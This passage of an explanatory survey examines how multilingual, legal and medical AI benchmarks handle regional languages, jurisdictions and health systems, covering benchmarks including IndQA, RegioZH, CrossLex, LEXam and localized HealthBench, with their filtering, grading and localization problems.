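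The models also do worse when the questions are translated into English. Translation errors probably explain part of this, because accuracy falls by 1 to 6 points even on questions whose answers are the same everywhere. On questions about facts from local sources, it falls by 6 to 12 points. The second drop is 5 to 6 points larger than the first for each model. This difference might arise because models recall knowledge more easily in the language in which they learned it. It might also arise because GPT-5.5 translated some local terms badly.

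Scores on questions whose answers depend on the country fall 5 to 8 points when the questions are translated into English. A plausible reason is that the original language was a clue to the country. A question in Hungarian about the voting age is almost certainly about Hungary, but its English translation could be about anywhere. Spanish and Arabic are much weaker clues because each is spoken in many countries with different laws.

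The labels are less reliable than they look in the table, because GPT-5.5 assigned them and human annotators gave the same label only 76% of the time. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the category for local sources is also partly circular. A question belongs there because the annotator believes that English sources rarely cover it, so lower scores are to be expected.

Romanou and colleagues then looked for questions about regional facts that the models as a group answered no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of all regional-fact questions, but more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. The researchers interpret this as missing knowledge, which is likely for many of the questions. But a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so Ghanaian and Nigerian experts should check a sample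 before anyone treats the figures as a measure of what the models don't know.

The overall ranking is a decent but imperfect guide to the best model for a given language. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first overall and in 55 of the 91 languages. Another model beat it in the other 36, though the lead was statistically significant in only eight of those languages.

### IndQA and its filter

Exams test what an education ministry or licensing board considers important. For IndQA, OpenAI instead worked with partners to recruit people who know Indian culture from many kinds of work. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions that 261 Indian experts wrote and reviewed. The experts include a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster who coaches top players, a newspaper editor and a professor who studies Odishan temples.

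The questions cover ten subject areas:

- architecture and design
- arts and culture
- everyday life
- food and cuisine
- history
- law and ethics
- literature and linguistics
- media and entertainment
- religion and spirituality
- sports and recreation

The questions are in Bengali, English, Gujarati, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. An even spread would put about 190 questions in each language but only 19 in each combination of language and subject, so a score for Odia questions about food, for example, would be very rough.

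Experts wrote a rubric and an ideal answer for each question, and other experts reviewed them. A model grades the responses. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report how often this grader agrees with the experts. That information would be useful for languages in which models may be weaker.

OpenAI tried each question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it complicates comparisons with other companies' models.

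Two models, A and B, could each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but make different mistakes, so that B answers 150 of the 400 questions A missed. A benchmark that kept only those 400 would give A 0% and B 37.5%, although they did equally well on the full pool. IndQA's filter is milder, because a question could be kept even if one of OpenAI's models answered it. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could put all of its models at a disadvantage, since a company's successive models may share weaknesses. A rival's narrow win on IndQA is therefore weak evidence that the rival is better, while a win for an OpenAI model is more convincing because the filter may have worked against it.

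OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, but the filter can distort that too. If B is A's successor rather than a rival, the same rise from 0% to 37.5% looks like a large improvement, even though B is no better than A on the full pool. Comparing two models that had no part in the filtering would be safer, especially if both models come from the same company.

OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to rank languages, because each language has its own questions. A low score in Punjabi could mean that the Punjabi experts wrote harder questions.

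### One language, five regions

A developer that adds a Chinese test to its evaluations may still be testing only one kind of Chinese. For *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 2,607 questions about expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Three experts in Chinese linguistics reviewed each question. A question presents a remark from a conversation and asks which replies show a correct (or incorrect) understanding of it. More than one reply can be right, and a model must select all the right ones and no others.

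In one example, a speaker recalls ordering a cup of *tiqiu* at a coffee shop as a child. The words literally mean "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore they can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model that has learned only the standard meaning might infer that the child played football in the shop.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models and a group of people.

| Region | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
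|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 42.7% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

The models' average score differs by up to 29 points between regions, while people's scores differ by less than 8. Each region has its own questions, so harder questions in some regions could explain part of the models' gap, but the human scores suggest that this isn't the main cause.

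When each region counts equally, DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 71.6% and GPT-5.1 averages 69.9%, so a single score for "Chinese" would show them as nearly equal. But DeepSeek-V3.1 leads by 19 points on Hong Kong's questions, while GPT-5.1 leads by 15 on Singapore's. A model's regional label also doesn't guarantee regional knowledge. SEA-LION, a model family aimed at Southeast Asia, scored 74.2% on Taiwan's questions but 36.9% on Singapore's.

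Telling a model to act as a regional expert helped a little. Across the five models Zheng and colleagues tested this way, accuracy rose by an average of just under 4 points for Hong Kong and Singapore, and by about 1 point for mainland China. Evidently, some of the relevant knowledge was in the models but went unused without the prompt. For Singapore, though, even the best model without such prompting trailed people by 22 points.

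*RegioZH* tests everyday language more than professional expertise, but doctors and lawyers also need everyday language to understand their clients. One Hong Kong question about a medical appointment contains no unusual terms, yet answering it requires knowing how public and private healthcare differ there. Models did better in standardized areas such as law, healthcare and government services than in food, transport or finance.

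The same thing may happen in other languages that several countries share. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, asking about regional facts in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. This measures the benefit of using Spanish, not overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which countries models know most about.

### Gaps in late 2026

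On translated tests, the strongest models have almost closed the gap between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports an average score of 94.0% across Global MMLU's 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports newer models' scores as a percentage of their English scores. The figures below are from November 2026.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
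|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

For Fable 5.2, the differences are now so small that they hardly matter for most purposes. Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions because a safety filter blocked them or the model didn't answer, and that share is larger than any of the gaps in the model's row.

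The gap is still substantial for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models, and expressing scores as percentages of the English score understates it. If Haiku 5.5 answered 88% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 77% correctly in Yoruba, and its error rate would nearly double, from 12% to 23%. A clinic or school with little money may be more likely to use a small model because it is cheaper. The models earned all of these scores at maximum reasoning effort, which costs more and takes longer than a typical chatbot reply.

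The best models also show signs of progress on local content, at least for India. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. That is only a point below its average on Global MMLU, a translated American test.

*INCLUDE-2.0* reported lower overall scores in November 2026, with the three leading models at 75% to 80%. The whole gap from 94% can't be attributed to local knowledge, because the three models are older than Fable 5.1 and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort. Even on questions with the same answer everywhere, the models scored only 77% to 81%, so these exams are harder than MMLU or contain more faulty questions. The differences between question types are more informative because they compare each model with itself, and all three models still scored lowest on facts from local sources.

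Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best one Romanou and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 4-31B, scored 67.3% overall and 57.0% on facts from local sources. Larger open-weight models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that increasing their size narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

The newest models have had fewer public tests on local questions than on translated ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers Global MMLU, MILU and the original INCLUDE, while the September card for Fable 5.1 covers only the first two. *RegioZH* appeared in November 2026, but its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.1, so the 22-point gap for Singapore may already be smaller.

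## Legal tests across jurisdictions

The correct answer to a legal question often depends on its jurisdiction, the territory or legal system whose law governs the question. A legal benchmark therefore has to specify which jurisdiction's law the model should apply.

### One contract, two answers

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel the contract. In Germany, the contract may need the consent or later approval of a parent or other legal representative.

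With a few more facts, this becomes a test question. The girl hasn't paid yet. When her parents hear about the purchase, they immediately refuse to approve it, but she wants to keep the membership. Does she have a contract with the seller? She does under the California rule, because cancelling is her choice, but not under the German rule, because her parents refused.

Suppose the question doesn't say where she lives, and the answer key follows California law.

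| Model's response | Score | Correct for a girl in Germany? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, unless she cancels | 1 | No |
| No, her parents' refusal ends it | 0 | Yes |
| Asks where she lives | 0 | A sensible reply |

A model could get full marks on a hundred questions like this without knowing any German law, and it would score zero if it applied German law perfectly. Adding "in California" to the question would make the answer key correct, but the question would then test only California law. Testing German law requires a second version with its own key.

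### Date, court and source

Laws also change, so a legal question needs a date. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built the *LEXam* benchmark from law exams that students sat between 2016 and 2023, and they warn that some official answers may now be out of date. They recorded the year of each exam, which lets users find the questions that a later reform affects.

The right answer to a legal question can also depend on which court hears the case. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who sues a company in an American federal court. The company makes most of its sales in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. The court needs to know the company's "principal place of business" to decide whether it can hear the case. The US Supreme Court has defined this as the place from which senior officers direct the company, so the answer is California.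 Without the reference to a federal court, a reader might reasonably choose Texas.

A benchmark that draws on only one court also misses much of a country's law. *BriefMe* (2025) tests models on written arguments submitted to the US Supreme Court, which hears few cases, rarely deals with ordinary contract disputes and doesn't rule on matters of pure state law. A high score on *BriefMe* would be weak evidence that a model could help a small-town American lawyer, let alone a foreign one.

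Finally, an answer key should name the statute or judgment behind each answer so that others can check it, as the Korean office task on law-firm advertising does. Naming a source doesn't remove every ambiguity. Vals AI's *LegalBench* page, which ranks models on the benchmark by Guha and colleagues, includes the question "Where in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure are notice requirements described?" The jurisdiction is clear because these rules apply in American federal courts. But Rules 4 and 5 both deal with notice, and the expected answer is Rule 4 only if "notice" means the first notice of a lawsuit.

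### LegalBench's American starting point

LegalBench has 162 tasks, all for English-language models. Most of its authors worked at American universities, with a few in Canada and France. Guha and colleagues acknowledged its "skew towards American law" and hoped that later contributors would add tasks from other jurisdictions.

Guha and colleagues organized the tasks around IRAC, a method taught in American law schools: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. They think this framework extends easily to other countries' law. But *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, a 2026 survey of legal benchmarks, finds that IRAC suits common-law systems, which rely heavily on earlier court decisions, better than civil-law systems, which rely mainly on written codes. The difference probably matters most for graded essays, because a grader who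 expects comparisons with past cases could undervalue a good answer from a civil-law country.

LegalBench no longer separates the leading models well. On 13 October 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5 first at 88.6%, with the next two models less than 0.3 points behind. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 82.2%, only about six points below Claude Fable 5 despite two years of rapid progress.

### Swiss law exams

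LEXam comes from Switzerland, a civil-law country, where Fan and colleagues collected 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich. The benchmark has 2,841 open questions, which call for a written analysis, and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. About 80% of the questions are on Swiss law, though some courses covered subjects such as international criminal law or US business law. The exams contained only 761 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, whose statements the researchers recombined into new ones, so the multiple-choice total overstates the amount of original material.

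Three language models compare each response to an open question with a model answer written by the professors, and the lowest of their three scores counts. To check this method, three lawyers with Swiss law degrees scored 50 responses. Any two lawyers' scores differed by about two points out of ten on average. The automated score was usually closer to the average of two lawyers' scores than the third lawyer's score was.

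GPT-5 did best on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. Multiple-choice scores depend heavily on the number of options. In a separate experiment with 385 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32. Fewer lucky guesses alone would have lowered it only to about 59%, so the model was apparently getting some of the four-option questions right by eliminating weak alternatives.

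Models did worse on Swiss law than on international or general topics, and worse in German than in English. These are largely the same finding, because only nine of the 1,596 open test questions on Swiss law are in English. The researchers chose not to translate questions because legal meanings can shift in translation. A low score on Swiss law could therefore come from the law, the language or harder exams. The test set also has 518 open questions in German on other topics, and comparing those with the Swiss law questions would help separate the causes.

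The human baseline comes from two people who answered 30 four-option questions about Swiss law. An undergraduate law student scored 60%, and a lawyer with doctoral-level training scored 80%. GPT-5 scored 62.7% on the full set of four-option questions. This suggests that a well-trained Swiss lawyer could beat the models of 2025, but results from one lawyer on 30 questions are weak evidence.

American professors have reported better results for models. According to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*, law professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on their own final exams, on the same curve as their students, and gave it marks from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 did no better and may have done worse. These results don't show that models know American law better than Swiss law, because the Maryland professors graded models against students, while LEXam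 grades them against a professor's reference answer. A Zurich student whose answer earned 70 on LEXam's scale might have been near the top of the class.

### The same facts in three jurisdictions

Yang and colleagues designed CrossLex to test whether models mix up legal systems. They chose 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in China, California and Germany. For each issue, they recorded the rule in each jurisdiction, along with its official sources. They then expanded each issue into seven sets of facts, with no terms that would reveal the country.

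A language model turned these facts into questions. Three other models then had to agree on the answer to each question and on the legal authorities behind it. Two reviewers with legal training, assigned according to their knowledge of the jurisdictions, checked the questions that passed. The final benchmark has 6,149 questions.

This process favours questions that strong models can answer, whereas *Humanity's Last Exam* filtered them out. CrossLex's construction therefore partly explains the high scores on its easier tasks.

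There are three tasks:

- **Single jurisdiction:** the model answers a multiple-choice question under the law of one named place.
- **Combination:** each option gives a conclusion for China, California and Germany, and the model picks the option in which all three are right.
- **Matching:** the model receives a pool of conclusions and must assign the right one to each jurisdiction.

The table shows accuracy on each task. The last column also takes citations into account, for single-jurisdiction questions only.

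| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching (all three right) | Single jurisdiction, with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 50.4% |

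Yang and colleagues call the drop in accuracy on the matching task a "binding gap", meaning that models can recognize plausible conclusions but fail to assign each one to the right legal system. Part of the drop may come from the format. In the combination task, a model that is sure about one or two jurisdictions can often rule out the wrong options, but this strategy helps less in the matching task.

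The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro look suspicious. GPT-5.6 matched each individual jurisdiction correctly about half the time and all three 43.7% of the time, so it got none right in at least 40% of the questions. A model that confused two countries would usually still get the third right, and GPT-5.6 had made almost no mistakes when asked about one jurisdiction at a time. Its citation score also fell by about half between the combination and matching tasks, even though Yang and colleagues scored citations independently of answers. Responses that the scoring program couldn't read would explain the drops in both accuracy and citation score. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern.

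GLM-5.2's results are better evidence of a binding gap. The model assigned the right conclusion to China on 78% of questions, to Germany on 83% and to California on 88%, but it got all three right on only 63%. It seems to have learned much of the law but to sometimes assign a jurisdiction the wrong rule.

The other problem is that a model can give the right answer without correctly citing the law that supports it, which Yang and colleagues call a "grounding gap". In the last column of the table, a wrong answer scores zero, while a right answer receives a citation score known as F1, which falls if the model leaves out required authorities or adds irrelevant ones. For example, if the key lists two sections of a statute and the model cites one of them plus an unrelated section, it scores half a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-jurisdiction questions correctly but averaged less than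 half a point per question.

This measure may be too strict. Reviewers checked that the listed authorities support the answer, but a lawyer might support it just as well with others. The low citation scores are also surprising, because three models had to agree on the authorities before a question could enter the benchmark, though that check may have been looser than the final scoring. Even so, a lawyer who receives a correct conclusion with the wrong citation still has to find the law before relying on it.

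Pooled scores can also hide a weak jurisdiction. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 80.5% overall on single-jurisdiction questions but 57% for Germany, compared with 95% for China and 90% for California.

People can disagree about what a good answer looks like even in international law, which is supposed to hold across borders. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot on the right to water, in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 scored between 51% and 58%. The researchers recruited reviewers mainly through four technology-policy communities and required at least two years of legal study or practice in human rights. When two people judged whether 40 responses covered the expected remedies, their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed hardly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.02).

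### Hallucination rates in three cities

Comparing a model's knowledge of the law in different cities is difficult because each place has its own statutes. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne et al., 2025) addresses this with functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system deals with it.

The researchers took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit and rewrote them as short scenarios without clues to the country. They set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn, and gave every version to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific legal provision and summarize it. It responded ten times to each version, and the researchers evaluated its most frequent response. Two lawyers on the team looked up the cited provision and compared it with the summary.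 They counted a mostly accurate summary as a minor hallucination and anything worse as a major one.

| Responses with a hallucination | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 45% | 55% | 61% |
| All topics, major only | 24% | 37% | 46% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

These rates measure how accurately a model described the law it cited, not whether its advice was right. The lawyers recorded a minor hallucination when a model correctly said that a Los Angeles landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). The model may have learned a citation that used to be correct, since legislators sometimes insert a new subsection and reletter the later ones. In a major case, a model supported its answer about a defendant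 who flees Sydney before trial with an unrelated provision on challenges to parole decisions. The rates for major hallucinations are therefore a better guide to potential harm, and Sydney's was nearly double that of Los Angeles.

The table also shows that models did about as well on employment law for Sydney as for Los Angeles. The Fair Work Act, which governs much of Australian employment, is a federal law. Models cited it 33 times and hallucinated in 39% of those cases. They cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, Sydney's state, 32 times and never described it accurately.

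Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about their laws online. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. Their explanation fits the contrast between Australia's federal and state laws, but not the result for London, since England and Wales have more people than California. California also puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may make it easier to cite; the models named 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. The Reddit problems may also lean towards American life, even without the local terms.

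All three models date from late 2024, and their successors probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the gap between cities could remain even if accuracy improved in all of them.

### When the user names no country

Curran and colleagues always told the models where a problem arose, but people who ask a chatbot for help often don't. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how models respond to prompts that don't mention a country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Chinese. Seven models, four American and three Chinese, answered every prompt under three sets of instructions. An annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's institutions each one assumed.

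Without added instructions, many responses stayed general or compared several countries. American models assumed the United States in 29% of their English responses and China in 43% of their Chinese ones. When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of all English responses assumed the United States and 53.3% of all Chinese responses assumed China. All seven models assumed the United States more often when prompted in English and China more often when prompted in Chinese.

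Under the single-answer instruction, Chinese models assumed the United States in 81% of English responses, compared with 70% for American models. A company in Nairobi that writes to its chatbot in English therefore can't avoid American defaults by buying a Chinese model.

Benchmarks also usually accept only one answer. If a question about the 16-year-old's contract is in English and names no country, a model that assumes American law will often match an answer key based on American law. The model then scores well for an assumption that would mislead a Chinese-speaking nurse in Toronto or an English-speaking student in Berlin. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that had applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers.

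The audit's percentages don't estimate how often people get the wrong country's law, because real users usually write more than a short phrase and their wording may reveal where they live. Wang and Suresh also can't tell how much of the effect comes from training data and how much from hidden instructions added by providers. They recommend that a chatbot ask for the location, or at least state which country its answer covers. Benchmark authors could support this by giving credit for asking when an item doesn't specify the location.

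### Whether local statutes close the gap

A system can also look up the relevant law before it answers (retrieval). The errors in *Place Matters* suggest that this should help. Only 0.5% of the responses cited a nonexistent law. The other hallucinations involved a nonexistent provision of a real law or a wrong summary, and a model that had the text could correct many of these. Web search also greatly improved models' scores on the occupational questions in ORQA, many of which depend on local rules.

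Finding the right text is harder. For a given problem and city, the three models in *Place Matters* all named the same law only about 40% of the time, and the same provision 8% of the time. More than one law can be relevant, but a system that retrieves the wrong one may mislead the user even if it summarizes that law perfectly. *Place Matters* also cites a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval still produced hallucinations.

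Yang and colleagues tested retrieval on CrossLex. Their system identified the jurisdiction, searched its laws by keyword and gave the results to the model. This helped the model choose correct answers more often in some settings but did little to improve the combined score for answers and citations. Keyword search is a basic method, and an AI agent that can read a statute, follow its cross-references and search again might do considerably better.

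Training small models on CrossLex questions improved their citations much more than retrieval did. But the researchers split the benchmark by sets of facts, not by legal issue, so the training and test questions probably cover many of the same issues. A model could learn which section governs a minor's contract in Germany from one set of facts and repeat that citation for another. A test on issues absent from training would show whether the models had learned to find the law or had memorized the citations.

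Retrieval also depends on knowing the jurisdiction. CrossLex names it in every question, but a user may not. A system that guesses the jurisdiction from the language of the question could search the wrong country's statutes. Its citations would still be real and its summaries accurate, so the mistake would be harder for the user to notice. Even the right statutes may not be enough in places like California and England, where court decisions can determine what the words of a statute mean.

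## Medical tests across health systems

Medical tests should transfer between countries better than legal ones, since human anatomy is the same everywhere. But treatment varies because countries approve different drugs, publish different guidelines and organize their clinics differently. Medical benchmarks usually test both kinds of knowledge without labeling which questions depend on the country.

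### Where medical benchmarks come from

*InclusionMed* (2026), by a research collaboration of the same name, reports an audit of 388 medical benchmarks, almost all of them from 2025 or 2026. Institutions in the United States released 37% of them, and those in China released 32%. The audit counted only the first institution listed for each benchmark, so a joint project between hospitals in Boston and Nairobi could count as American. 88% of the benchmarks include English.

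About 124 of the 388 benchmarks come from China, but only 69 of the 388 include any Chinese text. At least 55 benchmarks from China therefore seem to contain no Chinese text, although the collaboration says its language records are incomplete. A laboratory in Shanghai may well build its test from English-language papers or American exam questions.

The collaboration then chose benchmarks for an overall index of medical ability. It ran the same eight models on eight shortlisted benchmarks and dropped four. Three had become too easy for the best models, and on the fourth, HealthBench, the models' scores were too close together. It added a private set of 312 diagnostic cases to the remaining four benchmarks, adapting the cases from published records of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston.

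On this index, 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1 out of 100. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 48.9. Three of the five benchmarks give credit only for a flawless result, such as a correct main diagnosis with no unsupported additions, so a score near 50 doesn't mean that a model gets half of medicine wrong. The index has no scores for clinicians, so it can't show whether any model works at their level.

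One of the five benchmarks, CHI-Bench, consists of 75 administrative cases set in the United States. Many concern prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. GLM-5.3 ranked fourth on CHI-Bench but 14th on the tasks for healthcare professionals. A Norwegian hospital would probably care much more about the second result, but both count toward the same overall score.

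The rest of the index is also largely American. The collaboration could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Counting by source gives a higher number, since the Boston and CHI-Bench cases alone total 387. Of 2,331 grading criteria, only 27 concern whether a response suits the local context and available resources. The collaboration acknowledges that a rising score on these tasks wouldn't establish progress for populations and settings the tasks leave out.

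### How HealthBench scores a response

OpenAI's HealthBench drew on a much wider group: 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it. A language model wrote most of the conversations, and the physicians wrote a separate rubric for each one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark based on real clinical cases, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. It also notes that the physicians wrote in English and that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China.

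HealthBench's criteria can also carry negative points, for something a response shouldn't do. Once a language model has decided which criteria the response meets, a formula turns the points into a score:

score = total points for criteria met / maximum positive points

Suppose a rubric for a patient with chest pain awards 9 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for advising against driving and 5 for asking about other symptoms. It also deducts 8 points for recommending a certain drug. A response that meets the first two criteria scores 15/20, or 75%. If it also recommends the drug, it scores (15 − 8)/20, or 35%. In a country where doctors routinely recommend that drug, the 40-percentage-point loss would be a false penalty. A response can also miss points by omitting advice that makes sense only in the rubric author's country.

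### A first look at HealthBench in Japan

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge how well the conversations and their rubrics suited Japan. It rated 849 of the situations (17%) and 3,044 of the 5,000 rubrics (61%) as needing adjustment or not applicable.

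The paper presents the 61% as a share of criteria, but HealthBench has almost 49,000 criteria and the paper's total is exactly 5,000. This suggests that the model gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric. In that case, 61% is the share of rubrics with at least one local element, and the share of individual criteria could be far lower. If each rubric had 11 criteria and local elements were scattered at random, about 8% of criteria being local would give about 60% of rubrics at least one local element (1 − 0.92¹¹ ≈ 0.60).

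From the contrast between the two figures, Hisada, Endo and colleagues conclude that medical topics are often universal while the standards for a good answer depend on local norms. That is plausible, but a rubric with 11 criteria also has more chances to include something local than a short conversation does, which affects the contrast. The labels also came from a model rather than from Japanese physicians.

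GPT-4.1 scored 47.9% in English and 44.6% in Japanese. Its accuracy fell by about 7 points and its instruction-following score by 24. The grader compared Japanese responses with English criteria, so the drop may reflect differences in phrasing more than gaps in medical knowledge, as the researchers suggest.

### What localization changed

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) later adapted part of the benchmark for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*, using 79 conversations between a chatbot and patients or other laypeople. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted the changes. A Japanese specialist physician then accepted, rewrote or rejected each one, and two other Japanese physicians reviewed the result. The changes covered emergency numbers, drugs, insurance arrangements and guidelines, among other things. The final version has 1,022 criteria, compared with 1,030 in a plain machine translation.

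Changing only the names in a test can make it worse. The researchers illustrate this with a cough syrup case they used to brief the physicians. The original conversation was in Italian, and one criterion penalized a false statement about the product's ingredients. Suppose the Italian syrup doesn't contain a certain ingredient but its Japanese counterpart does. If a translator replaces only the brand name, a model that correctly says the Japanese syrup contains the ingredient will lose points. The physicians had to change what the criterion treated as an error so that it still penalized false statements.

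The effect on a score is clearer in a case about chest pain, which came from a conversation in Brazilian Portuguese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the Japanese-speaking user to call an ambulance on 119, Japan's emergency number, and not to drive. The translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers and deducted points for not suggesting aspirin. The response scored 51% by that rubric and 84% by the localized one, although only four of the 25 verdicts had changed.

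Recruiting authors from 60 countries can make the whole benchmark less American, but the case also shows that each criterion may still reflect the country its author had in mind. If that country is Brazil, the criterion is no more valid in Japan than one written for the United States.

### Stable rankings, different verdicts

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues tested 18 models on both versions. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, from 42.4% to 45.1%, and the rankings were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. This statistic compares the order of every possible pair of models in two rankings:

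tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so a tau of 0.817 means that the two rankings put 139 pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, because (139 − 14)/153 = 0.817.

Rankings can stay the same under a badly adapted criterion, partly because it may lower every model's score. In the chest pain case, none of the 54 responses (three from each model) earned the 9 points for the emergency call under the translated rubric, while 48 did under the localized rubric.

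Some of the differences still matter to a buyer, however.

| Model | Translated version | Localized version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.5% | 61.3% |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8% | 31.7% |

Weblab-MedLLM is gpt-oss-120b trained further on synthetic data from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams. It beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 2 points on the translated benchmark but trailed it by more than 6 on the localized one. A Japanese clinic that relied on the translation might therefore have picked the weaker model. Localization also widened the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b from 6.5 to 12.8 points. Commercial models generally gained the most from localization, perhaps because they were already giving good Japanese advice that the translated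 rubrics didn't reward.

To isolate the effect of the rubrics, the researchers took the 44 cases in which the conversation was the same in both versions and graded the same responses twice, once with each version's rubric. The grader changed its verdict on 17.7% of the criteria whose text had been modified. It also changed its verdict on 7.3% of the criteria whose text was identical, because it isn't perfectly consistent.

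| Type of change to the criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| New wording with no change of substance | 10.7% |
| Any change to the text | 17.7% |
| Adaptation to Japan | 25.5% |

The difference between 17.7% and 7.3% suggests that rewriting changed the verdict on roughly one modified criterion in ten. The effect was larger for adaptations to Japan, about 15 points above the result for new wording alone. These figures don't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many cases they expected to need changes.

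Some verdicts changed because the physicians had repaired mistakes in the original benchmark. Reviewers flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems were already in the English text. In one rubric for a woman with postpartum depression, a response could earn 7 points for suggesting that she skip or split a dose of her antidepressant, and lose 10 for the same advice if it didn't tell her to consult her psychiatrist first. Several physicians had contributed to the rubric, and nobody had reconciled their views. Another criterion was just the unfinished phrase "Uses heavily technical terms like."

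The work was fairly cheap given its findings. The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total for 80 cases, budgeted at roughly an hour each. At that rate, localizing all 5,000 conversations would take about 5,000 hours and 54 million yen. A language model could do most of the drafting, since the specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. But the physicians were needed to set priorities, remove duplicates and catch superficial changes, such as naming a Japanese institution that didn't offer the service in question.

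### Physicians' opinions and published guidelines

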